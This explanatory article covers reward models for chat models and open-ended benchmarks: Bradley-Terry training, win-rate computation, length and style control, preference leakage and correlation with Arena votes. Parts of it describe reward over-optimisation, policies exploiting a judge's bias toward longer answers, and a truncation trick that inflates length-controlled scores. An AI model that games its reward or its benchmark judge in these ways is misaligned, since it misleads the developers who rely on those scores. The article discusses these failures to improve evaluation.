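# Using reward models to raise a chat model's scores on open-ended benchmarks

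## What reward models and open-ended chat benchmarks are

A reward model scores or compares a chat model's answers. Developers use it to pick the best of several answers, or to train the chat model to write better ones. An open-ended chat benchmark is a test whose requests have many acceptable answers, such as requests for writing, advice or explanation. Its usual result is a win rate, which is the share of comparisons in which people, or a language model used in their place, prefer one model's answer to an opponent's. A tie counts as half a win. Reward models and these benchmarks both exist because nobody can write an answer key for much of what people ask of a chat model.

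### Requests without an answer key

If a chat model is asked to "write a cover letter for a junior accounting job", a grader can check a few things mechanically, such as the letter's length or whether it names the job. But two letters can pass every such check while one is plainly better, and a third good letter may share hardly a sentence with either. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates the problem with two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, one by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one by GPT-4o. A reader can only say which poem is better, whereas an answer to "who is president of the United States?" is right or wrong.

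Older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE do not solve this problem. Researchers developed them for translation and summarisation, and they count how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference text. This is reasonable when good answers resemble each other but, according to *MinosEval* (2025), works less well when they differ in style and content. For example, an excellent cover letter gets a poor score if it uses different words from the reference.

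Such requests are common. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues had contractors categorise the prompts customers were sending. About 57% were open-ended generation or brainstorming, and about 18% were classification or question answering. These customers were early users of one OpenAI interface, so the shares may be different today. The researchers also tested whether training on easily graded tasks carries over to other tasks. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of academic language tasks, and compared the resulting models with InstructGPT, which had learned from human preferences. On customers' prompts, labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers 78% of the time against the FLAN model and 79% against the T0 model.

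People can compare responses without an answer key. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) designed their method for tasks where a person can recognise good behaviour but not necessarily demonstrate it. They found that in some domains people gave comparisons more easily than numerical scores.

Training and evaluation both rely on noisy comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers had passed a screening test and worked from detailed instructions, but any two of them agreed only about 73% of the time. At that rate, if labellers choose independently, even a perfect predictor of the majority's choice would match a single labeller at most about 84% of the time.

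### From preferences to a score

Researchers call the chat model the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward). A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in a given situation. For a chat model, the situation is the prompt and the action is the whole answer.

A *preference pair* is one prompt with two answers. An annotator, which may be a person, a language model or an automatic check, marks one answer as chosen and the other as rejected. Ranking more than two answers produces several pairs at once. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank four to nine answers to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.

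The most common reward model is a *scalar* one, which outputs a single number per answer and no text. Developers usually start from a trained language model, remove the layer that predicts the next word, and put in its place a small layer that outputs one number, r(x, y), for prompt x and answer y. No annotator ever supplies the right value of that number. The training data hold only choices, so something has to connect scores to choices, and that is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

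$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

Suppose the reward model gives cover letter A a score of 2.5 and cover letter B a score of 1.5. The difference is 1, and 1/(1 + e⁻¹) is 0.73, so the model predicts a 73% chance that an annotator will prefer A. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 2 gives 88% and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess, where the difference between two players' Elo ratings gives one player's chance of beating the other.

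To fit the scores, developers minimise the average of this loss over all preference pairs:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,\,\text{chosen}) - r(x,\,\text{rejected}))}}$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the annotator's choice. If the annotator chose letter A, the loss on this pair is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the annotator chose B, it is −log 0.27, or 1.31. Each training step raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's, with the largest changes where the reward model had the order wrong. When annotators disagree, the scores settle at a compromise. If 73 out of 100 prefer A, the loss is smallest when A's score is almost exactly 1 higher than B's. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, describes this procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

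The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes neither the predictions nor the loss. Ouyang and colleagues had to set the zero point themselves, shifting the scores so that answers written by their labellers averaged 0. The added constant can also vary from prompt to prompt, because the loss only compares answers to the same prompt. A score of 2.5 therefore means nothing by itself, and a 3 on one prompt does not show a better answer than a 2 on another. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore treats the reward model as a proxy, to be tested on comparisons held back from training and on what happens when developers use it.

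The formula also simplifies how people choose. It implies that a large enough gap in scores makes the choice practically certain, but annotators make mistakes even on easy pairs. Christiano and colleagues corrected for this by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which keeps any predicted probability at or below 95%. A harder problem is that a single score has to represent everything a reader might value. If one labeller likes short letters and another likes detailed ones, a scalar reward model can only average their preferences. Ouyang and colleagues found that their reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices of labellers whose data they had trained on and 69.6% of the choices of labellers they had not seen, which is about as well as one labeller predicts another.

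### The training objective

A developer with a reward model can leave the policy as it is and filter its output, sampling N answers and keeping the one with the highest score (best-of-N). The alternative is to change the policy itself. The standard objective for that fits on one line:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)$$

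Here π is the policy and π_ref is a frozen copy of it from before this stage of training. The first term is the average score the reward model gives to the policy's own answers, which training is meant to increase. The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from the frozen copy. KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from the copy's, and β sets how heavily this change is penalized.

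For a single sampled answer, the penalty is β times the natural logarithm of how many times as likely the answer has become. If the policy is now ten times as likely as the frozen copy to write an answer, the penalty is 2.3β, or 0.23 points of reward when β is 0.1. A larger β keeps the policy close to where it started, and a smaller one lets it change more to raise the reward.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) separates the reward model's score from the unknown true reward that it approximates. Training raises the score in the hope that the true reward rises too, and the penalty for moving away from the starting model helps the policy keep abilities it already had. Ouyang and colleagues added their penalty to limit over-optimisation, where the score keeps rising after real quality has stopped improving. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human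 Preferences* (2019), policies that the researchers allowed to move further from the starting model earned more reward but wrote less natural text.

The penalty is common, but Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) set β to zero by default in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* because the penalty did not improve their results.

### Policy, reward model and benchmark judge

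A language model can play three roles in this work. The policy writes the answers. The reward model scores or compares answers so that developers can train the policy or select from its output. The benchmark judge decides which of two answers wins on an automatic benchmark. Two of the best-known automatic benchmarks are AlpacaEval 2.0, with 805 questions, and Arena-Hard, with 500 harder ones.

The reward model and the benchmark judge serve different purposes but can be the same kind of model, or even the same model. Lambert reproduces the judge's instructions from MT-Bench, a chat benchmark from 2023, which are to compare two answers for helpfulness, accuracy, depth and so on, disregard length and order, and finish with a verdict for A, B or a tie. A developer who trains a policy on those verdicts is using the same, unchanged judge as a *generative reward model*, meaning a language model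 that gives its score or preference as text. The literature often doesn't separate the two. Lambert treats generative reward models and language-model judges under one heading, and Liu and colleagues use "LLM-judge" for reward models as well. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) lists reward-model training among the established uses of such judges.

The overlap matters because the judge is supposed to be a check on the training. Ouyang and colleagues had the same problem with human judges, since the labellers who supplied the training comparisons also helped with the final evaluation. They hired a second group who had produced no training data, and that group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first. When the judges are language models, the equivalent check can give a different result.

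In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned copies of two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each set of answers. They then compared these "students" in pairs on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0, using the models that had written the training answers as judges. They measured the percentage by which each judge's win rate for its own student exceeded the average of the two judges' win rates for that student. If each judge gave its own student a 60% win rate and the other judge gave that student 40%, the average would be 50% and the measure would be 20%.

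For the Mistral student models of GPT-4o and Gemini, it was 28.7% on Arena-Hard and 18.4% on AlpacaEval 2.0. For the students of GPT-4o and Llama, it was close to zero, so a related judge does not always bias the result.

In that experiment, the policy learned to copy the judge's own answers. When a policy trains on a reward model, it writes the answers itself and receives only preferences. Li and colleagues also tested something close to this with the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini. The students first learned from human-written data, then produced pairs of answers, and the future judges marked the better one in each pair. The bias fell to 7.7% on Arena-Hard and 2.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0. The test used only one pair of judges and one small student model, and the students trained directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Still, it suggests that preferences carry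 over from judge to policy through feedback alone, though more weakly than through imitation.

Much of the effect seems to come from the style of the answers. In a follow-up test, Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove their style but keep their content, and the bias between the GPT and Gemini students dropped from 17.5% to 9.0%. The bias was smallest on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics, and larger on subjective ones such as writing, which are common in open-ended benchmarks.

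A shared preference is not bad in itself. If the reward model, the judge and readers all favour clear, accurate letters, then training towards that preference is the goal. But the win rate can also rise because the policy has picked up habits that its judge happens to reward, so the win rate alone is not enough to distinguish the two cases. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) states that agreement between a judge and a related model does not count as independent verification. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, calls the problem "evaluator entanglement" and recommends fixing the panel of judges and measuring its agreement with an independent set of human judgments.

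### A short history

The method is older than chat models. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, showed people pairs of video clips one or two seconds long and fitted a reward function to their choices. They used it to train agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots, one of which learned a backflip from about an hour of human feedback. OpenAI applied the idea to language models in 2019 and to summaries in 2020. Its *Learning to summarize with human feedback* describes the summary work for general readers. InstructGPT followed in early 2022. Labellers preferred the answers of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. OpenAI used nearly the same procedure to train ChatGPT, which it released later that year. From 2023 on, much more of the work was public. AlpacaEval and MT-Bench replaced human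 raters with a language model, and outside developers began to publish downloadable reward models. RewardBench, the first benchmark for reward models, appeared in 2024. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than a hundred reward models alongside general-purpose language models. Developers have since moved much of their training effort to mathematics, code and other tasks where a program can check the result. Liu and colleagues noted in March 2026 that training for requests like the cover letter still depends mostly on a reward model or a language-model judge.

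## How a win rate is computed on an open-ended benchmark

An automatic benchmark run needs a fixed list of prompts, the policy under test, an opponent whose answers never change, and a judge. The developer collects the policy's answers, has the judge compare each one with the opponent's, and turns the verdicts into a percentage, the win rate. Benchmarks do this in different ways, which can change the win rate by tens of points.

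### One run, step by step

Arena-Hard v0.1 takes its 500 prompts from Arena, the public site where users compare two anonymous chat models. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, started with 200,000 prompts from the site. They removed duplicates, longer conversations and anything not in English, and sorted the rest into 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo then checked each prompt for seven qualities, such as specificity, complexity and the need for expert knowledge. The researchers dropped prompts with fewer than six of the seven, and topics whose average was below five. They picked 250 of the remaining topics at random and took two prompts from each. Most of the selected prompts are technical, since topics like game development and mathematical proofs score high, while "Flirty Texting Strategies" scores low.

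The policy answers each prompt. The opponent is a version of GPT-4 from March 2023. Its answers come with the benchmark, so it doesn't have to run again.

The judge, a later GPT-4 Turbo, receives the prompt and both answers. It first writes its own answer to the prompt, then compares the two answers it received and gives one of five verdicts, ranging from a strong preference for one to a strong preference for the other, with a tie in the middle. It then repeats the comparison with the answers in reverse order, so 500 prompts produce 1,000 verdicts.

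The second pass is needed because judges are sensitive to the order of the answers. In *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025) had GPT-4o pick the better of two answers in both orders, without explaining its choice. It chose different answers in the two orders in 58.3% of cases on AlpacaEval's prompts and 50.7% on Arena-Hard's. If a judge picks whichever answer comes first, the policy gets one win and one loss, which counts the same as a tie. The bias cancels out, but that prompt doesn't help distinguish the two models.

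If the policy wins 520 of the 1,000 verdicts, ties 60 and loses 420, its win rate is (520 + 30)/1,000, or 55%, counting each tie as half a win. Arena-Hard modifies this count by giving a heavy loss more weight than a narrow one. It also fits a Bradley-Terry model to the verdicts and computes the win rate from the fitted scores. When every comparison involves the same opponent, the result equals the weighted share of wins. The fit becomes useful when the benchmark adds corrections for style.

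The last step is to compute a confidence interval, which Li, Chiang and colleagues do by *bootstrapping*. A program draws 1,000 verdicts at random from the original 1,000, putting each one back after drawing it, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It computes the win rate of the new set, repeats this 100 times, and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. In the published ranking, Llama 3.1 70B scored 55.7%, with an interval from 52.8% to 58.4%. A developer whose new policy scores 57% where the old one scored 55% therefore has little evidence of an improvement. The interval covers only chance variation. If the judge favours long answers, every resampled set has the same bias, and the interval does not widen to reflect it.

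### AlpacaEval, MT-Bench and Arena-Hard

Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeArena*, describe an open-source program that runs the main benchmarks of this kind, and they list each one's original settings:

| Benchmark | Prompts | Opponent | Default judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 single requests | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Win rate, raw and length-controlled |
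| MT-Bench | 80 two-turn dialogues | None in the usual mode | GPT-4 | Average grade from 1 to 10 |
| Arena-Hard v0.1 | 500 hard prompts | GPT-4 (March 2023) | GPT-4 Turbo | Win rate, raw or style-controlled |
| Arena-Hard v2.0 | 500 hard prompts and 250 creative-writing prompts | o3-mini (hard), Gemini 2.0 Flash (creative) | GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 | Separate win rates for the two parts, style-controlled |

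AlpacaEval's prompts represent what people typed into the public demo of Alpaca, an early chat model from Stanford. Its judge outputs a single token naming the better answer, without giving any reasoning, and the benchmark records the probability that the judge assigned to the policy's answer. If that probability is 0.8, the policy gets 0.8 of a win. The win rate is the average over all 805 prompts. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) explains that the benchmark shows each pair of answers in one random order, whereas Arena-Hard uses both orders.

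MT-Bench usually does not produce a win rate, because GPT-4 grades each answer separately instead of comparing it with another model's answer. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which introduced the benchmark, found that strong language models agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with each other. That result did much to justify automatic judging.

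MT-Bench grades bunch together. Li, Chiang and colleagues compared 20 leading models and counted the pairs whose confidence intervals did not overlap. These made up 22.6% of pairs on MT-Bench, 83.2% on AlpacaEval and 87.4% on Arena-Hard. MT-Bench grades also bunch together when developers compare training methods. In *Alignment Through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) raised the AlpacaEval win rate of a Qwen 2.5 7B model from 34.0% to 49.1%, while its MT-Bench grade went from 7.71 to 7.78.

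All four benchmarks still appear in 2026 papers. Lushtaku and colleagues ran them on recent open models, and Liu, Yu and colleagues used Arena-Hard v2.0 in their March 2026 work on reasoning judges. But the older opponents are now weak. With Gemma 4 31B as the judge, Lushtaku and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, won 78% on AlpacaEval and 81% on Arena-Hard v0.1, but 50% on v2.0. A policy that wins four comparisons in five has little room to show a gain, so v2.0 is the more informative test for strong models. For a very weak model, the older versions work better. Apertus-8B won 13% on v0.1 and only 2% on v2.0.

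### Correcting for length and style

Judges tend to prefer longer answers. Dubois and colleagues measured this effect by changing only the instructions given to GPT-4 Turbo. Its normal answers are the baseline AlpacaEval compares other answers against, so they score 50% by definition. The model scored 64.3% when told to answer with as much detail as possible and 22.9% when told to be concise.

*Length control* estimates what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long. It starts by fitting a logistic regression to the judge's preferences. In slightly simplified notation, the regression is:

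$$P(\text{policy preferred}) = \text{logistic}\left(a + b\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{L_{\text{policy}} - L_{\text{opponent}}}{s}\right) + c\,d_x\right)$$

The logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), also turns score differences into probabilities in the Bradley-Terry model. The term *a* is the policy's general strength relative to the opponent. In the second term, the two L's are the answers' lengths, *s* is the standard deviation of the length differences, and *b* measures how strongly length affects the judge's choice. The tanh function flattens out, so lengthening an already very long answer barely changes this term. The last term accounts for how hard each prompt is for the opponent, with d_x as the difficulty of prompt x and *c* as how much that difficulty matters for this policy.

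Dubois and colleagues estimate the prompt difficulties once, from all the models on the leaderboard, and then fit *a*, *b* and *c* separately for each model. That way, adding a new model does not change the scores of the old ones. To get the controlled win rate, they set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities over the 805 prompts.

Suppose a long-winded policy has *a* = −0.4 and *b* = 1, and its answer to some prompt is one standard deviation longer than the opponent's. Without the prompt term, the sum is −0.4 + tanh(1) = 0.36, which gives a predicted 59% chance of winning. Removing the length term as well leaves −0.4, which gives a 40% chance. If all prompts were like this one, the policy would have a raw win rate of 59% and a controlled win rate of 40%, so controlling for length would make it look worse than its opponent instead of better.

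In the GPT-4 Turbo experiment, length control narrowed the range of win rates from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. It did not remove the advantage of long answers for every model. The controlled win rate of a June 2023 version of GPT-4 was 21.6% with concise answers, 30.2% with normal ones and 33.8% with detailed ones. Some of that gain may be real, because added detail can improve an answer.

The correction also changed the order of the leaderboard. One entry, a Mistral model that Snorkel AI had trained with the help of the reward model PairRM, used best-of-16 selection. Its raw win rate was 34.9%, against 23.6% for GPT-4, but its answers were almost twice as long. After length control, its win rate fell to 30.0% and GPT-4's rose to 38.1%. Dubois and colleagues found that open models trained on human or model preferences lost the most places. They consider this consistent with developers having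 exploited the judge's bias toward longer answers.

This correction creates a new way to cheat. A developer could cut most of a model's answers to a few characters and leave intact only those that clearly beat the opponent's at about the same length. The regression would then attribute the losses to shortness. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7% but the controlled rate was 25.9%. They added a mild penalty on large values of *b*, which lowered the controlled rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

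*Style control* extends the idea to formatting. Li, Chiang and colleagues add four terms to Arena-Hard's Bradley-Terry model, one for the difference in length and three for the differences in how densely the answers use headings, bold text and lists. They divide each difference by the sum of the two values. A gap of 20 tokens (the word pieces that language models read and write) therefore gives 0.02 between answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 between answers of 40 and 20. The regression estimates each feature's effect together with the models' strengths, and the controlled score leaves out the style effects.

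They tested it on Llama 3.1 70B with different instructions:

| Instruction | Raw score | Style-controlled score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.5 | 41.7 |
| Explain in as much detail as possible | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| Use as much formatting as possible | 44.9 | 34.9 |
| Never use formatting | 37.5 | 39.9 |

The instruction to be detailed raised the raw score by nine points and lowered the controlled score by two. Li, Chiang and colleagues conclude that nobody can game the controlled scores through length or formatting, but their experiment shows only that simple instructions like this one did not work on the three models they tried.

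These corrections make the benefit of training on a reward model look much smaller. Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on a reward model's scores with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Its raw AlpacaEval win rate rose by 35 points, from 10.0% to 45.3%, while its length-controlled rate rose by 23 points, from 17.3% to 40.5%. On Arena-Hard, the gain was 22 points raw and 14 with style control. On both benchmarks, controlling for length or style removed roughly a third of the gain.

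That third may have some value. A longer answer is better for a reader who wants more detail, and the regression cannot distinguish useful detail from padding. Dubois and colleagues list the wish to compare answers at equal length as a simplifying assumption of their method. The two figures measure different things, so it makes sense to report both.

### From votes to ratings on Arena

On Arena, a user types a prompt, two unnamed models answer it, and the user votes for the better answer. There is no fixed opponent or list of prompts, so a model's simple share of wins would depend on which opponents it happened to face. Arena instead fits a Bradley-Terry model to all the votes, which gives each chat model one rating, chosen so that the differences between ratings best predict which model won.

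Arena reports these ratings on the scale of chess ratings. To convert a Bradley-Terry score, one multiplies it by 400/ln 10, or about 174, and adds a constant that has no effect on the differences. The chance that a user prefers model A to model B is then:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

| Rating gap | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
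| Expected win rate | 51% | 53% | 57% | 64% | 76% | 91% |

A 100-point lead means that users would choose the lower-rated model about one time in three. Two models whose ratings differ by 10 points are almost impossible to tell apart in a single conversation.

The formula can also convert a win rate into a rating difference. The same gain in percentage points represents more progress when the win rate is already high. Against the same opponent, going from 50% to 60% corresponds to a gain of 70 rating points, while going from 85% to 95% corresponds to 210.

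Arena gives a model a public rating only after it has at least 1,000 votes, according to its policy page, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*. If the model's opponents are equally strong, 1,000 votes leave its win rate uncertain by about 3 percentage points either way, or roughly 20 rating points. New and leading models can appear more often than others, so the regression gives less weight to frequent pairings.

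Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists several changes to the calculation. In July 2025 Arena replaced bootstrapping with a formula that gives nearly the same confidence intervals much faster. It also strengthened two existing filters. One discards surplus copies of very common prompts (about 10% of votes), and the other discards conversations in which a user tried to find out which model was answering (less than 4%). Since September 2025 Arena has also excluded users with statistically abnormal voting patterns.

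In March 2026 Arena started turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons partway through, and in May it began counting those votes. It found that users favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been talking to. Arena corrects for both biases as style control does for length, by adding a term for each to the regression. These conversations also contain longer and harder prompts, so a rating from late 2026 is based on a somewhat different mix of requests from one in 2025.

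### How closely the automatic benchmarks follow Arena

Votes are slow and expensive to collect, so a developer can't gather thousands of them for every version of a policy. An automatic benchmark costs $10 to $20 per model. To show that it is a fair substitute for votes, its makers usually report the *Spearman correlation* between its ranking of models and Arena's. The correlation is 1 if the two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

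The correlations with Arena reported at release were very high. Dubois and colleagues reported that length control raised AlpacaEval's correlation from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models. Li, Chiang and colleagues reported 0.986 for Arena-Hard when they applied style control both to the benchmark and to Arena's votes on hard English prompts. The correlation was 0.932 without style control on either side and with all of Arena's English votes. Both Arena-Hard figures are for 20 leading models, on which length-controlled AlpacaEval reached only 0.919.

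In November 2025, Liu, Liu and Cohan repeated the test with 23 models, using Arena's style-controlled ranking from April 2025. They also averaged each benchmark's ranking with the ranking from IFEval, a set of 541 prompts that needs no judge because a program can check whether responses follow the instructions.

| Benchmark | Correlation with Arena | After averaging with IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 0.905 | 0.946 |
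| Arena-Hard, style-controlled | 0.882 | 0.936 |
| AlpacaEval | 0.761 | 0.891 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 0.746 | 0.925 |
| IFEval alone | 0.919 | |

Every benchmark tested correlated less well with Arena than its makers had reported at release, and AlpacaEval's correlation had dropped the most. On AlpacaEval's length-controlled version, Gemma 2 9B scored 44.9% and Llama 3.1 405B scored 39.2%, although Gemma ranked 74th on Arena and Llama ranked 22nd.

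IFEval alone correlated better with human votes than either of the judged benchmarks, even though it mostly tests whether a model follows formatting instructions. Adding it to either benchmark also improved the correlation, so it seems to measure something that the judges don't. Length and style control make a benchmark harder to game, but they did not raise its correlation with human votes in this set of models.

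Liu, Liu and Cohan suggest that the correlations fell because the newer models are stronger and harder to rank. Lushtaku and colleagues found something similar when seven general-purpose language models judged 20 recent models' answers to 100 English prompts from Arena. The judges' correlations with the human ranking were between 0.67 and 0.78. With only 20 models to rank, the uncertainty is large, and the interval for the best judge ran from 0.47 to 0.92. AlpacaEval's correlation may also have fallen partly because it was compared with a different Arena ranking, since Arena had no style-controlled ranking when Dubois and colleagues made their comparison.

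A high correlation across models is weak evidence that a benchmark can accurately compare a policy before and after training, which is the comparison a developer usually cares about. The 23 models range from Gemma 2 2B to Gemini 2.0 Flash, and a benchmark can rank such a wide range well but still get small differences wrong. Lushtaku and colleagues also used a judge to estimate Arena ratings directly, and their best method was off by 54 points per model on average. An error of that size would make one of two equally good models appear to have a 58% win rate against the other. None of these studies tested what happens when a policy has learned to produce responses that the judge scores highly.

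### Win rates from different set-ups are not comparable

A win rate depends on the prompts, opponent, judge and scoring method. In Li, Chiang and colleagues' ranking, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 is the opponent, so it scores 50%. GPT-4 Turbo from January 2024 scores 78% against it. If the newer model had been the opponent, the older one would have scored 22% with the same answers.

The win rate also depends on which model is the judge. Dubois and colleagues had three models judge the same AlpacaEval answers, and Mistral Large's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 28.2% when Claude 3 Opus was the judge and 45.5% when Mistral Large judged itself. All three judges ranked the five compared models in the same order, but they may not agree on models with closer win rates.

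Recent papers often change these settings but keep the benchmark's name. Yang and colleagues report results on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, but they use GPT-4o as the judge for both. Their AlpacaEval opponent is GPT-4o instead of GPT-4 Turbo, and their Arena-Hard opponent is GPT-4 Turbo instead of the March 2023 GPT-4. Their comparisons between training methods are still valid, because they evaluated every method with the same set-up. But their 47.5% for Llama 3.1 8B can't be compared with scores on the public AlpacaEval leaderboard.

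Even papers that follow a benchmark's rules may have to choose a judge. Arena-Hard v2.0 has two default judges, and Liu, Yu and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 over Gemini 2.5 because its versions are easier to identify. Lushtaku and colleagues replace the original judges with open models and ask for two scores from 0 to 10 instead of a verdict. They warn that their results do not match the published leaderboards. In their runs, Olmo-3-7B-Think won 53% on Arena-Hard v0.1 and 15% on v2.0, so a score reported only as "Arena-Hard" is hard to interpret.

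Some of these changes are unavoidable, because companies retire old models, including default judges, and can update a hosted model without changing its name. Even within one paper, Llama 3.1 70B scores 55.7% in Li, Chiang and colleagues' main ranking and 44.5% in their style experiment. The safest practice is to evaluate the starting and trained policies together, with the same judge, opponent and settings, and to publish those settings and the individual verdicts with the result.

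## Choosing a reward model design

A policy in training needs a reward for every answer it writes. *Step 3.5 Flash* (StepFun Team, 2026), the technical report on a Chinese chat model, describes using 512 prompts in each round of training on human-preference tasks and drawing 8 answers to each, so the reward model has to judge 4,096 answers per round. A reward model that examines each answer more closely may catch more mistakes, but it needs extra computation for every one of those answers.

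Developers must also choose between pointwise and pairwise judging. A *pointwise* reward model gives each answer its own score, which a training algorithm can use directly. A *pairwise* reward model compares two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Comparing is often easier than scoring because a strength in one answer, such as a cover letter, can reveal a gap in the other. But a pairwise verdict can depend on the order in which the answers are presented, and the developer still has to turn verdicts into rewards.

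### Scalar models

Scalar reward models usually score one answer at a time, and developers train them on preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. In 2024 many researchers tried to improve on that loss, with little success. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, tested several alternatives for Skywork AI's first reward models, and the plain Bradley-Terry loss did best. They gained more from selecting data, cutting about 378,000 public preference pairs to roughly 80,000.

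*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) replaced those models with eight new ones, which have 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The new models again use the plain loss but were trained on far more data. The team collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million after two stages of checking.

The first stage covered about a million pairs and ran in eight rounds. Human annotators checked a small "gold" set under strict rules, such as using a search engine for factual claims and having code executed. In each round, the team trained a reward model on pairs that language models had labelled, then tested it on the gold set to find its weak spots. For each gold pair that the reward model got wrong, a program retrieved eight similar pairs from the unchecked data. For each pair it got right, the program retrieved fewer as the model's confidence rose,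 with four pairs at 60% and one at 90%. Several language models then labelled the retrieved pairs, using similar human-checked pairs as examples in their prompts, and the team combined their votes.

The second stage filtered the remaining tens of millions of pairs without human help. The team kept a pair if its original label agreed with a reward model trained only on human-checked pairs, and with either the best reward model from the first stage or the language models' verdict. Swapping "chosen" and "rejected" in the discarded pairs and adding them back improved the reward model further, which suggests that many of the discarded labels were wrong.

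Checking the pairs mattered more than adding more of them. In an early version of the project, adding 12 million unchecked pairs gave no improvement over the small starting set. In a separate test of a single round, filtering by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. Annotators added 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and the two answers, and 3.2 when they also had written guidelines, search engines and other tools. Each of these tests covers only part of the process, because the team did not have the resources to repeat all of it.

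Scalar models take little compute to run. A language model can read a whole prompt and its answer in one pass, but it needs another pass for each token it writes, one after the other. A scalar model writes nothing, so it needs only the first pass.

The main weakness of reward models trained on chosen and rejected answers is that they learn whatever separates the two, including length and formatting. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) try to correct this with two kinds of artificial training pairs. In the first, a language model rewrites an answer to make it better or worse in one respect, such as factual accuracy, and the better version is labeled as chosen. In the second, two existing answers are placed under an unrelated question and labeled as a tie, because an answer shouldn't win for being longer when neither one answers the question.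 The method doesn't require a list of the misleading features in advance, but it relies on a language model to identify the qualities that matter and to change one without changing much else.

A scalar score also comes without an explanation, and scoring the same response again gives the same number, so a developer who doubts a score can't get a more accurate one by using more compute.

### Models that score several attributes

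A multi-attribute reward model scores an answer separately on attributes such as accuracy and length, so a cover letter that is accurate but far too long can score well on the first and poorly on the second. Like a scalar model, it receives a prompt and one answer, but it returns several scores, which the developer or a further network combines into one reward.

The best-known examples date from 2024. In NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset, annotators rated each answer for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and NVIDIA used these ratings to train its Nemotron reward models. ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter model, uses 19 attributes. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes ArmoRM's training data as 569,000 examples from several public datasets, each with ratings for only some of the attributes.

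Training on such data is a regression, typically with the squared difference between the predicted and actual ratings as the loss. The loss leaves out attributes that have no rating for a given example. ArmoRM then uses a small *gating network* to weight each attribute according to the prompt. Suppose a cover letter scores 3 for helpfulness, 4 for correctness and 2 for verbosity, and the gating network sets the weights at 0.6, 0.3 and −0.1. The reward is then 1.8 + 1.2 − 0.2 = 2.8.

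The additional scores come from the same pass through the model, so this design uses about as much compute per answer as a scalar model of equal size. It can still require a lot of compute if the model is large. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, for example, has more than 40 times as many parameters as the largest Skywork V2 model.

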